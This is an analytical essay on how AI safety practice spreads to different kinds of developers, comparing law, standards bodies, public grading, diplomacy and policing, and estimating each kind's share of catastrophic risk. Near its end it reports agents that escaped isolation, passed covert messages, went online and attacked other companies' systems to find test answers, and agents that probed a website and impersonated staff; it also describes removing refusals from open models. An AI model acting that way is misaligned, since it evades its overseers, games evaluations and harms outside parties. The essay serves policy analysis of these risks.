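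States have far more money than criminals and most companies. The US Army has awarded the software company Salesforce a ten-year contract worth $5.6 billion for AI-enabled systems, according to Inkstick. That averages $560 million a year, nearly 19 times the rough cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So a state programme that skips a $250,000 set of tests does so for reasons other than a lack of money.

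States can also exempt themselves from the rules they make for everyone else. The EU's AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws in the world, doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. If a contractor also sells the same system to hospitals, the law applies. An exempt system may still have to meet an army's own standards, but in the American case the new board can waive any that aren't in statute.

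Secrecy protects a state programme from embarrassment as well as from spies. Hegseth's memo refers to further projects in classified annexes, and researchers have seen only the unclassified Chinese requests. A bad test result is also less likely to reach the press from a state programme than from a company, because an official who leaks classified results risks prison.

A state can also have its hackers steal a good model instead of training its own. The Russian group stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. Stealing a frontier model's weights would be much harder, but a foreign intelligence service is among the few thieves likely to manage it.

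A government could also compel a careful domestic developer to supply a careless state programme. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and the American Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put defence orders first.

### Don't states fear losing control?

One could object that states are the organisations least likely to tolerate an AI system they can't control. Armies want weapons that obey orders, and the Chinese Communist Party is wary of rival sources of power. China's framework warns about loss of control, and the Pentagon excluded Claude partly because it feared the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Governments also have more to lose than a start-up, which can simply go bankrupt.

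We can use the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled to show how much this fear might help. Suppose two hostile states are racing, with A ahead of B by 0.2. Each values its own safe win at 1 and the other's at 0. If a disaster also counts as 0, as before, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

Now suppose that both states dread a disaster and count it as −1. If A's safety level is s, B has to go down to s − 0.2 to overtake, which means a disaster with probability 1.2 − s. B gives up when overtaking is worth no more to it than letting A win:

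(s − 0.2) − (1.2 − s) = −(1 − s)

This gives s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. Fear makes the race safer, but for the winner to choose full safety and remove the danger completely, both states would have to count a disaster as −4, which is four times as far below losing as winning is above it. Hegseth's comparison between slowness and imperfect alignment suggests that he weighs the two very differently.

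The best recent evidence that governments share this fear comes from diplomacy between the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*. Two rivals probably wouldn't set up such a channel unless they thought something could go wrong.

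It commits them to little, however, and doesn't require either army to disclose a project, let alone stop one. The Chinese statement used a different name, "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, so the two sides may not mean the same thing by it. Probasco and colleagues, writing months earlier, thought binding commitments unlikely but hoped that discussions could produce minimum technical standards for military decision systems.

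Leaders who want control can also fail to get it. Probasco and colleagues report that China's army sees AI decision systems partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. The officers who most need such a system may be the least able to notice when it is wrong. Faults are also reported slowly in a secret programme, because few people know enough to report them and those who do may be afraid to. The Soviet Union valued control as much as any state has, yet anthrax escaped from Sverdlovsk. According to Alibek, somebody removed a clogged filter and didn't record it in the logbook, so the next shift started the machines without one.

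## Which ways of spreading safety practice reach which kind?

A developer will adopt a safety practice only if it knows of the practice, can apply it, and either wants to or has to. Knowledge alone isn't enough, since the workers at Sverdlovsk presumably knew what their filters were for. A diffusion channel, meaning any route by which safety practice spreads from one developer to another, fails if any of these three conditions is missing.

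Suppose a channel tells 90 per cent of developers about a test, half of those can run it, and a tenth of those who can are willing to. Only 4.5 per cent of all developers then run the test. Telling everyone about it would raise this to 5 per cent, while making half of the able developers willing would raise it to 22.5 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

Under-resourced developers mostly lack the ability to adopt safety practices, while negligent developers, principled opponents, criminals and state programmes lack the will. Criminals and state programmes are also hard to force.

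### Published research and free tools

Almost any developer can read a paper or download a tool. AISI offers Inspect, a program that runs safety tests on a model, for free, and METR offers a free draft framework. In late September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for making a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a training run is acceptably safe. According to the blogger Zvi, the guidelines include containing and monitoring the model, writing down dissents before the run, and getting approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He thinks that if OpenAI did all of it, this would be far better than current practice but still not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI.

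A small developer could copy the written dissents in an afternoon, but not the approvals if it has four employees and no head of safety. A negligent company probably has the staff to adopt the guidelines within weeks, but a published document gives it no reason to.

The best evidence that free material does little by itself is that many developers leave parts of their model cards blank, even though the templates are free.

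### Industry bodies and standards

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Future of Life Institute, its members, who also include Meta, have agreed to tell each other about flaws that could compromise a model's safety, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, but it did not say which members or what they shared.

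Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have the four highest grades in the AI Safety Index. The institute found no information about xAI or Mistral sharing details of threats with other companies in this way. The forum seems to be a good way for fairly careful companies to learn from each other, but most of the careless developers are outside it.

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 with Microsoft, IBM, Adobe, SpaceX and more than 30 other companies (Shivam, *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*). Members contribute open tools, such as Microsoft's AI agents that look for bugs and a method from IBM and Red Hat for checking software updates for tampering. Small developers can use these tools without joining. Defaults in shared tools, such as Hugging Face's safer format for storing models, can reach even inattentive developers because the safety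 practice comes with the tool.

But the alliance's tools mostly protect people who run software from attack. They don't assess whether a model is too dangerous to publish. The alliance also exists partly to persuade regulators not to impose blanket restrictions on open-weight models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic haven't joined.

These three companies are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in September that they were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They originally wanted federal oversight, but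 a draft White House order didn't win enough support within the administration.

The planned AI authority is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA gets its power from the law, which requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The AI authority has no such law behind it, and its founders haven't said how they would enforce its standards.

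The AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may launch might not reach careless developers at all. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and most developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the body will become a barrier to competitors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

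### Two older voluntary programmes

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. From 1989 its main trade association required members to follow a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. In the early years the association didn't require outside inspections or expel members for breaking the code.

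In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tracked about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Firms that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. A firm could apparently benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner plants.

Using data up to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. But in a companion study they estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69 per cent. A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people.

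If AI is similar, a voluntary body could do quite well at preventing weight theft and agent hijacking, but much worse at stopping a model from helping someone attack a hospital that has no connection to the developer.

Companies that make DNA to order provide the other precedent. A customer submits a genetic sequence and receives the DNA by post, so someone could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check both the sequence and the customer. The members claim to have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity for making genes.

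Eighty per cent is impressive for a voluntary scheme. It probably stops careless or impulsive buyers, but a determined buyer can go to the other 20 per cent. Screening can also fail at companies that do it. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with simple tricks and ordered them from 38 providers, 36 of which shipped them. A buyer would still need considerable skill to turn the fragments into a virus.

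The consortium had advantages that AI bodies lack. Its members sell a physical product and can refuse a suspicious order, whereas a developer that publishes weights never sees its users. Dangerous sequences are also easier to list than dangerous requests, which can look like ordinary programming requests.

### Staff who change jobs

Someone who has run dangerous-capability tests knows things that papers leave out, such as which odd results to worry about and how to explain them to an impatient manager. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, which published the first detailed safety framework in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within nine months.

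Staff tend to move to employers that pay more, which is a problem for under-resourced developers. If a specialist earns $400,000 at a leading company, a university that can pay $120,000 will have to rely on specialists who are idealistic or willing to help part-time. Negligent companies can afford the salary, but a new employee may have no power there. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023. xAI later published a framework that scored well for describing how AI could cause harm and very badly for preventing it. This is what we would expect if the company gained an expert but gave him no authority, though outsiders can't tell how much of the framework was his work.

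Staff can also spread information when they leave. According to AI Central, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that both were gambling with lives. His warning attracted a lot of attention because he had inside knowledge of both companies.

### Public grading

The Future of Life Institute says its AI Safety Index is meant to make companies' practices comparable and so create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". In April 2026 the institute also emailed companies a survey with questions about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety teams.

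Five of the nine companies answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't. The five that answered also have the five highest grades. If answering had nothing to do with grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126, because there are 126 ways to choose five companies from nine.

But answering itself counts towards the grade. It is one of ten indicators in one of the six areas, so if reviewers gave each indicator equal weight, it could add at most about 0.07 points to a company's score:

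4.3 ÷ (10 × 6) ≈ 0.07

Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87, so this alone could explain why Z.ai is ahead, but it can't explain Meta's 0.45 lead over Alibaba. The true effect could be larger than 0.07, because the answers also gave reviewers evidence for other indicators, and nearly half of the questions concerned whistleblowing. Companies willing to talk to outsiders are probably somewhat more careful, though less so than the perfect match between answers and grades suggests.

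The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, but he is promoting his own project, and internal discussions are hard to check. He is right that companies had little interest in the survey at first, but Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, also reported five participants in the previous edition, so participation hasn't grown since then. xAI, previously a regular participant, failed to answer this year for the first time. A company that gets bad grades may stop cooperating.

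Z.ai seems easier to reach than its grade suggests. It answered the survey, and its chief executive signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No other chief executive of a company in the index signed it. Neither action required much of Z.ai, so this is only mild evidence that it would accept free help.

Grading can't reach most of the tail, because nobody has time to grade 20,000 adapters.

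### Help from government institutes

A government institute can supply the specialists a small developer lacks, and Stanford HAI reports that such institutes have spread to more countries. But they spend much of their effort on the most capable models, which is sensible because those are the first to have new dangerous abilities, but leaves little for other developers. Industry insiders cited by ETV Bharat say that even the American institute, CAISI, lacks the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex frontier systems properly.

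At the test prices assumed earlier, an institute with $10 million a year for small developers could pay for 40 basic sets of tests, 200 reduced sets or 5,000 sets of automatic questions. Even the automatic questions would reach only an eighth to a half of the adapters. The institute would achieve more by testing the few open-weight models that most adapters build on and publishing the results.

Institutes can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, as AISI and CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Everyone else then learns of the danger, but too late for anyone to recall the weights. Testing before release needs the developer's agreement, which a Chinese company would probably give more readily to a Chinese institute. One such institute is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose founding dean, Yi Zeng, is one of the index's reviewers.

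### Law

Law can reach unwilling developers, both negligent companies and principled opponents, because it applies whether or not they agree with it. It can also add to what the leading companies already do. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. California's law requires a report within 15 days of discovering such an incident, and New York's within 72 hours.

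The thresholds decide who has to comply.

| Law | Who must have a safety framework | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with annual revenue above $500 million | Cheaper models and developers with lower revenue |
| New York (RAISE Act) | The same | The same, plus universities doing academic research |
| Illinois (SB 315) | The same, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Cheaper models, developers with lower revenue, and government bodies |
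| EU (AI Act) | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Less capable models, exclusively military systems and nearly all adapters |

At the rough price estimated earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $83 million and 10²⁵ FLOP about $8.3 million. So in practice the American laws exempt every university and charity, even without an explicit exemption. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that New York and California use the same thresholds and that only New York explicitly exempts academic institutions.

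The revenue test also exempts some rich companies. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was only about a fifth of the threshold, despite its huge market value. Even if it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it wouldn't need a framework under any of the three state laws. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the first version of New York's law instead covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Spending on training is a better sign than revenue of whether a developer could afford to test its models.

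Compute thresholds also miss efficient developers. A developer that could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with an eleventh of the computation would need only about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. Thresholds miss distilled models too, because much of the student model's ability comes from computation used to train the teacher model. New York's law as first signed covered developers that spent at least $5 million on distilling a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

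Adapters mostly fall outside the European rules as well. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a 10²⁵ FLOP model, a modification that large would cost about $2.8 million. A $1,000 fine-tuning job that removes every safeguard falls far below that threshold.

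The Illinois definitions leave out governments. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, limits "person" to individuals and nongovernmental organisations and excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

For covered companies, the outside audit in Illinois is probably the most important new requirement, since King and Lenox's study suggests that promises need checking. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result, according to the same text. The penalties are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover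 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes audits for every developer whose models are no more than a year behind the best. That would cover most of the 10 to 20 companies close to the frontier, whatever their revenue. The paper also suggests that government buyers require audits and that governments clarify insurance cover for AI risks, which would influence companies that need government customers or insurance for those risks.

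AI Central objects that compliance costs favour large companies, which already have lawyers. This is reasonable, and the thresholds are one answer to it. It also objects that open-weight developers can't host outside evaluators because they have no central organisation. That is true of a loose group of volunteers, but Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai are companies with offices where an evaluator could work before they release a model.

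Open weights do make enforcement harder after release. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, and access returned only after the department lifted the order. No such order could have recalled GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to be able to shut down models they host, but thezvi points out that it doesn't cover open-weight models.

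Australia plans a law for all "frontier AI" companies that want to operate there, with a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't set any thresholds yet. The paper describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models", so the law may miss the same developers as the other laws do.

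### Diplomacy

On 9 November 2026 France announced the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands also supported. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies that signed promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. Neither the United States nor China signed.

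Mistral's signature is useful because it gives outsiders a recent promise to hold the company to. But Mistral can't keep the promise about shutdowns for its open models, and it hasn't kept its earlier promise from Seoul. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) says the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Britain and Japan pointed to the expertise of their safety institutes, which might help governments that want to test models but don't know how.

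Diplomacy is nearly the only channel aimed at state programmes, since other governments can't fine them or arrest their managers. But a forum such as the new US-China dialogue can hardly reach a military project that the diplomats know nothing about.

### Policing and denial of access

Criminals won't adopt safety practice, so the aim is to catch them or take away their tools. This can work to some extent. In February 2024 police from ten countries seized the servers of LockBit, then the largest ransomware group. Ransomware payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Chainalysis attributed the fall partly to the police and partly to victims who refused to pay.

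AI companies can deny access by banning accounts, but large operations are difficult to spot. The 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's first complaint about Alibaba allegedly came from about 25,000 fraudulent accounts over six weeks, as Shivam reports. Alibaba denied it. If the figures are right, each account averaged about 27 exchanges a day:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 42 ≈ 27

A single programmer could easily send that many. Anthropic presumably had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or identical instructions. Banning accounts also doesn't stop a criminal from using a model they have already downloaded. Compute controls, such as export limits on advanced chips, can stop some developers from training a large model but hardly affect anyone who adapts an existing one.

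### Do safety techniques also help hostile builders?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on one pattern in its internal activity. Erasing this pattern in the 13 open-weight models they studied stopped most refusals with little damage to other abilities. The research helped show how fragile safety training is, but it also gave the makers of "abliterated" models their method for removing refusals.

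Other techniques have a similar problem. Training a model to follow its operator's intentions is safety work, but the operator could be the Russian team that designed drones to choose their own targets. A criminal can use a good test of hacking ability to choose which model to download. But a hostile builder has no use for request filters and refusals, because they limit what the user can do.

State programmes are the hardest case because better control could prevent an accident and encourage deployment at the same time. Suppose a hostile state would use a new weapons system with a probability of only 20 per cent, because its generals fear losing control of it, and that using it carries a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous accident. The total chance of an accident is 2 per cent. If other countries share techniques that cut the risk to 2 per cent per use, the generals may use the system with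 a probability of 80 per cent. The chance of an accident falls slightly, to 1.6 per cent, but the state is four times as likely to use the weapon on someone. (These numbers are invented too.)

The United States faced this dilemma with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. After 2001 it reportedly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard them, with training, fences and detection equipment. It didn't share the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its own warheads. Guards and fences made theft less likely without making the weapons much more useful in war.

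AI developers could make a similar distinction. They could publish advice on security, incident reporting and who should approve a release, because such advice hardly helps anyone cause harm. They could share biological test questions privately with developers they have checked, and delay publishing a method for removing safeguards until they know whether a defence exists. Withholding all research on control would make less sense, because companies develop much of it anyway for customers who want models that follow instructions, and hostile builders can already copy what is in the products.

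The table shows which channels reach which of the five kinds of developer. The judgements follow from the definitions and the evidence above, which is thinnest for state programmes.

| Channel | Under-resourced developer | Negligent developer | Principled opponent | Criminal actor | State programme with divergent goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and free tools | Partly: gets the knowledge but may lack staff to use it | Weakly: able to use them but has no reason to | Weakly: new evidence may persuade a few | Can backfire: may use them to remove safeguards | Partly: adopts whatever improves its own control |
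| Industry bodies and standards | Partly: can use shared tools without joining | Weakly: can stay out, or join and change little | Weakly: unlikely to join | No: has no reason to join | No: secrecy rules out membership |
| Staff movement | Weakly: cannot match salaries | Partly: can hire experts but may give them no authority | Weakly: tends to hire people who agree | No: specialists avoid it | Partly: can hire experts but limits whom they talk to |
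| Public grading | No: too small and numerous to grade | Partly: works if customers or investors care | Weakly: may be proud of a bad grade | No: has no good name to lose | No: graders cannot see the work |
| Government institutes | Strongly: supply missing skills, but for few developers | Partly: may decline or ignore the results | Weakly: rejects even free work it opposes | No: avoids contact | Weakly: might accept only its own country's institute |
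| Law | Weakly: mostly below the thresholds | Strongly: if it is above the thresholds and enforcement is real | Strongly: under the same conditions, whatever it believes | Weakly: already breaks the law | No: often exempt |
| Diplomacy | Weakly: only through help that governments offer | Weakly: promises have no penalties | Weakly: can decline to sign | No: takes no part | Partly: the main route, but with little verification |
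| Policing and denial of access | Not suited: needs help rather than punishment | Weakly: bans can slow copying but do not add testing | Weakly: its beliefs are legal | Partly: arrests and bans work until it downloads a model | Weakly: its government protects it |

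## Which kind contributes most to catastrophic risk?

Negligent developers close to the frontier probably contribute the most to catastrophic risk, with state programmes not far behind. This ranking is fragile, because one capable open-weight release could put criminals first, and the accidents of 2026 are a serious reason to think that the careful leading companies belong there instead.

### A rough formula

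A kind's contribution to catastrophic risk over some period, say ten years, depends on three numbers. N is how many actors of that kind there are. The second number, q, is the chance that any one of them holds a dangerous capability before defences have adapted to it. The third, h, is the chance that an actor who holds it causes a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. Multiplying them gives the contribution:

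N × q × h

Every number in the table is invented. The table includes careful leaders such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind only for comparison.

| Kind | N | q | h | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent developers | 8 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| State programmes | 5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Careful leaders | 3 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Principled opponents | 3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| Criminal actors | 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
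| Under-resourced developers | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The eight negligent developers represent some of the 10 to 20 companies within about a year of the frontier. The thousand under-resourced developers are a small part of all adapters, because the count leaves out people whose work has little bearing on catastrophic risk, such as someone who teaches a model Icelandic. Careful leaders have a q of 1 because they get each new capability first, when nobody has prepared for it. Criminals have the highest h because they already intend harm, though few of them want a catastrophe.

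The total of about 0.1 is meaningless, but the order changes easily under values a reasonable person could believe. If one open-weight release raised q for criminals from 0.001 to 0.02, their contribution would be 0.1, by far the largest. If instead only h for the leaders rose, from 0.005 to 0.02, they would come first with 0.06. If h for state programmes rose from 0.02 to 0.027, they would overtake negligent developers.

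### When multiplying misleads

The product is really the expected number of catastrophes, which is close to the chance of having one only when the numbers are small. Suppose that q for criminals were 0.5. The product would be 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5, and no probability can be above 1. If the hundred groups act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.025)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

The error is tiny for the numbers in the table. Negligent developers have a 3.9 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe, rather than 4 per cent.

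Shared causes are a bigger problem for the formula. A q of 0.02 for criminals could mean that a dangerous model is already public and each group separately has a 2 per cent chance of mastering it. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then nearly 10 per cent. But it could also mean that there is a 2 per cent chance of a release so easy to use that all hundred groups master it at once. Then there is a 98 per cent chance that nothing happens and a 2 per cent chance of a release that leads, on average, to about five catastrophes. The product is 0.1 in both cases, but in the second, criminals are less likely than negligent developers to cause any catastrophe.

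The formula also doesn't settle whom to blame. If a negligent developer publishes the weights that raise q for criminals, the extra 0.095 appears in the criminals' row, although the developer could have prevented it. Moving it to the developer's row would raise the figure for negligent developers from 0.04 to 0.135. Either method is fine as long as each catastrophe is counted only once. It makes more sense to count it under the developer when deciding whom to influence, because laws and audits reach companies more easily than gangs.

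### How much time defenders get

The size of q depends on whether a capability spreads faster than defenders can prepare for it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that the price of any given ability falls, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the biggest spenders also get more for their money, so they stay ahead and usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. This gives defenders time to prepare for a dangerous ability after they learn of it and before most attackers have it.

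In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a pathogen, and that a single attack could kill millions of people. But she doubts that governments can keep such an ability away from terrorists indefinitely. To enforce a rule about the frontier, they only have to track the largest data centres, whereas a rule about a fixed ability would require them to track more and more people, because something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to nuclear bombs needing less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land is a suspect.

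Toner would rather use the buffer to make society harder to hurt. Her suggestions include helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, building the newest AI defences into common software, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. She presents these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

An invented example shows why the speed of this work matters. Suppose a new hacking skill would work against 1,000 hospitals, and defenders repair a tenth of the remaining vulnerable ones each month. If attackers get the skill after six months, 531 hospitals are still vulnerable. If defenders repaired 30 per cent a month, 118 would be. Reaching 118 at the slower pace would take about 20 months, so tripling the speed of repair protects more hospitals than tripling the attackers' delay to 18 months.

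Pilz and colleagues also hope that leading companies will use their better models to defend everyone else, but give several reasons this could fail. Some fields favour the attacker, so even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. The leaders' advantage also shrinks if models approach a point where more computing no longer makes them much more useful. Finally, the advantage is largest against individuals. Authoritarian states and irresponsible companies can train models much closer to the frontier, which is why their q in the table is far higher than that of criminals or under-resourced developers.

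Open weights weaken the protection against individuals, who can download a model that is only about half a year behind.

The lag also helps defenders only if they know it has started. AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. They don't always share what they know quickly. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a list, compiled by the cybersecurity company Manifold, of 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents caused harm that their operators hadn't intended. The median time between the first harmful action and disclosure was 70 days. If the lag is six months, a 70-day delay uses up more than a third of it.

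### Deliberate misuse

Criminals depend on other people's models, so a company that hosts its own model can monitor and ban them. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that this protection is gone now that strong models such as DeepSeek's run on local hardware, where nobody can detect misuse or enforce a safeguard. That is true of the model itself, but somebody who wants to make a pathogen still needs laboratory skill and materials, and suppliers can screen their customers. The average h for criminals also hides how much they vary. An average of 0.05 could mean that five groups out of a hundred would certainly cause a catastrophe and the other 95 never would. People who want mass deaths seem to be rare, so most of the danger from criminals could come from a handful of groups like Aum Shinrikyo.

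The strongest argument for ranking negligent developers first is that several of them supply what an attacker needs, even though they don't want anyone to misuse their models. Anyone can download these developers' models, which are near the frontier and refuse few requests. A state or a leading company might have a better model, but neither would give it to a stranger without conditions.

A principled opponent of refusals is probably more dangerous than a negligent company with the same model, because it would leave out safeguards even if they were free. The table therefore gives principled opponents an h three times that of negligent companies. Their contribution is still low because hardly any of them are near the frontier. If there were five such developers and half got near the frontier in time, their contribution would be 5 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.075, nearly twice that of the negligent developers.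 The formula leaves out their political influence. If they help defeat a law on testing, the effect shows up as a higher h for negligent companies.

State programmes have the money to be near the frontier, and a government can do catastrophic harm on purpose without breaking its own laws. It could do this through surveillance, without a pathogen. The Malian platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards, and a government that used such a system to end all opposition for decades would arguably have caused a catastrophe even if the technology worked as intended. But governments have a lot to lose from a war or a pandemic, and other governments can threaten to retaliate.

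Under-resourced developers matter least for misuse, except that some dangerous abilities may first appear in small, specialised models, as Pilz and colleagues point out. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, about a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. At the rough price calculated earlier, that much computing costs under $100. A university group could build a biological design tool that no leading company has, and it might have nobody who can judge whether the tool is safe to publish.

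Careful leaders have filters, bans and staff who look for misuse, but they also make mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the lapse lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The chats were with contractors rather than the general public, which presumably limited the danger. Still, the filters are one of the main reasons for giving Anthropic a low h, and they were off for 133 million conversations.

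### Loss of control

Accidents depend on what an AI system is connected to as well as how capable it is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the scenarios researchers have described and sorted them into three degrees of severity, but didn't estimate how likely they are. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and expensive to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and means human extinction. The cause can be misalignment, where the system pursues something its operators don't want, or an ordinary malfunction. The danger is greatest where the stakes are high, such as in critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself, and where the system has broad permissions.

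On that account, state programmes have a high h because they put AI into weapons and command systems, and secrecy makes faults harder to notice. The leading companies have the most capable models and increasingly use them to develop the next ones. Negligent companies will have similar models about half a year later, with less monitoring and nobody who can order a halt.

One company can't remove this danger by being careful. Pilz and colleagues imagine a leading developer that correctly decides a model is uncontrollable and refuses to deploy it. Training keeps getting cheaper, so more and more developers can build a similar model, and one of them may eventually deploy it. They think a collective pause would work only while few developers can build such a model. If this is right, a growing share of the danger comes from the tail rather than the leaders.

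Principled opponents would be worse than negligent developers here too if their models were equally good, because a developer that thinks loss of control is science fiction has little reason to prepare for it. Criminals would give their agents harmful goals and might not care about containing them, but they mostly use older models or ones that a provider can switch off. Most adapters connect their models to very little. For example, the AI system at the charity that answers farmers' letters can send a foolish letter but can't shut down a power grid.

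Small organisations do have accidents with agents, though. In October 2026, agents in an alignment test run by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, looked for weaknesses in Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents didn't reach any private data.

Time to adapt helps much less with loss of control than with misuse. Toner says her argument doesn't cover loss of control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than themselves. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. The first developer to build a dangerous system therefore matters more for loss of control, and it will usually be one of the leading developers.

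### What happened at the leading companies in 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face turned out to be the work of a large group of OpenAI's own AI agents. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using versions with weaker safeguards than customers get. It had intended most of the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents instead found a way to leave each other messages, got online and attacked other companies' systems to look for answers to the test.

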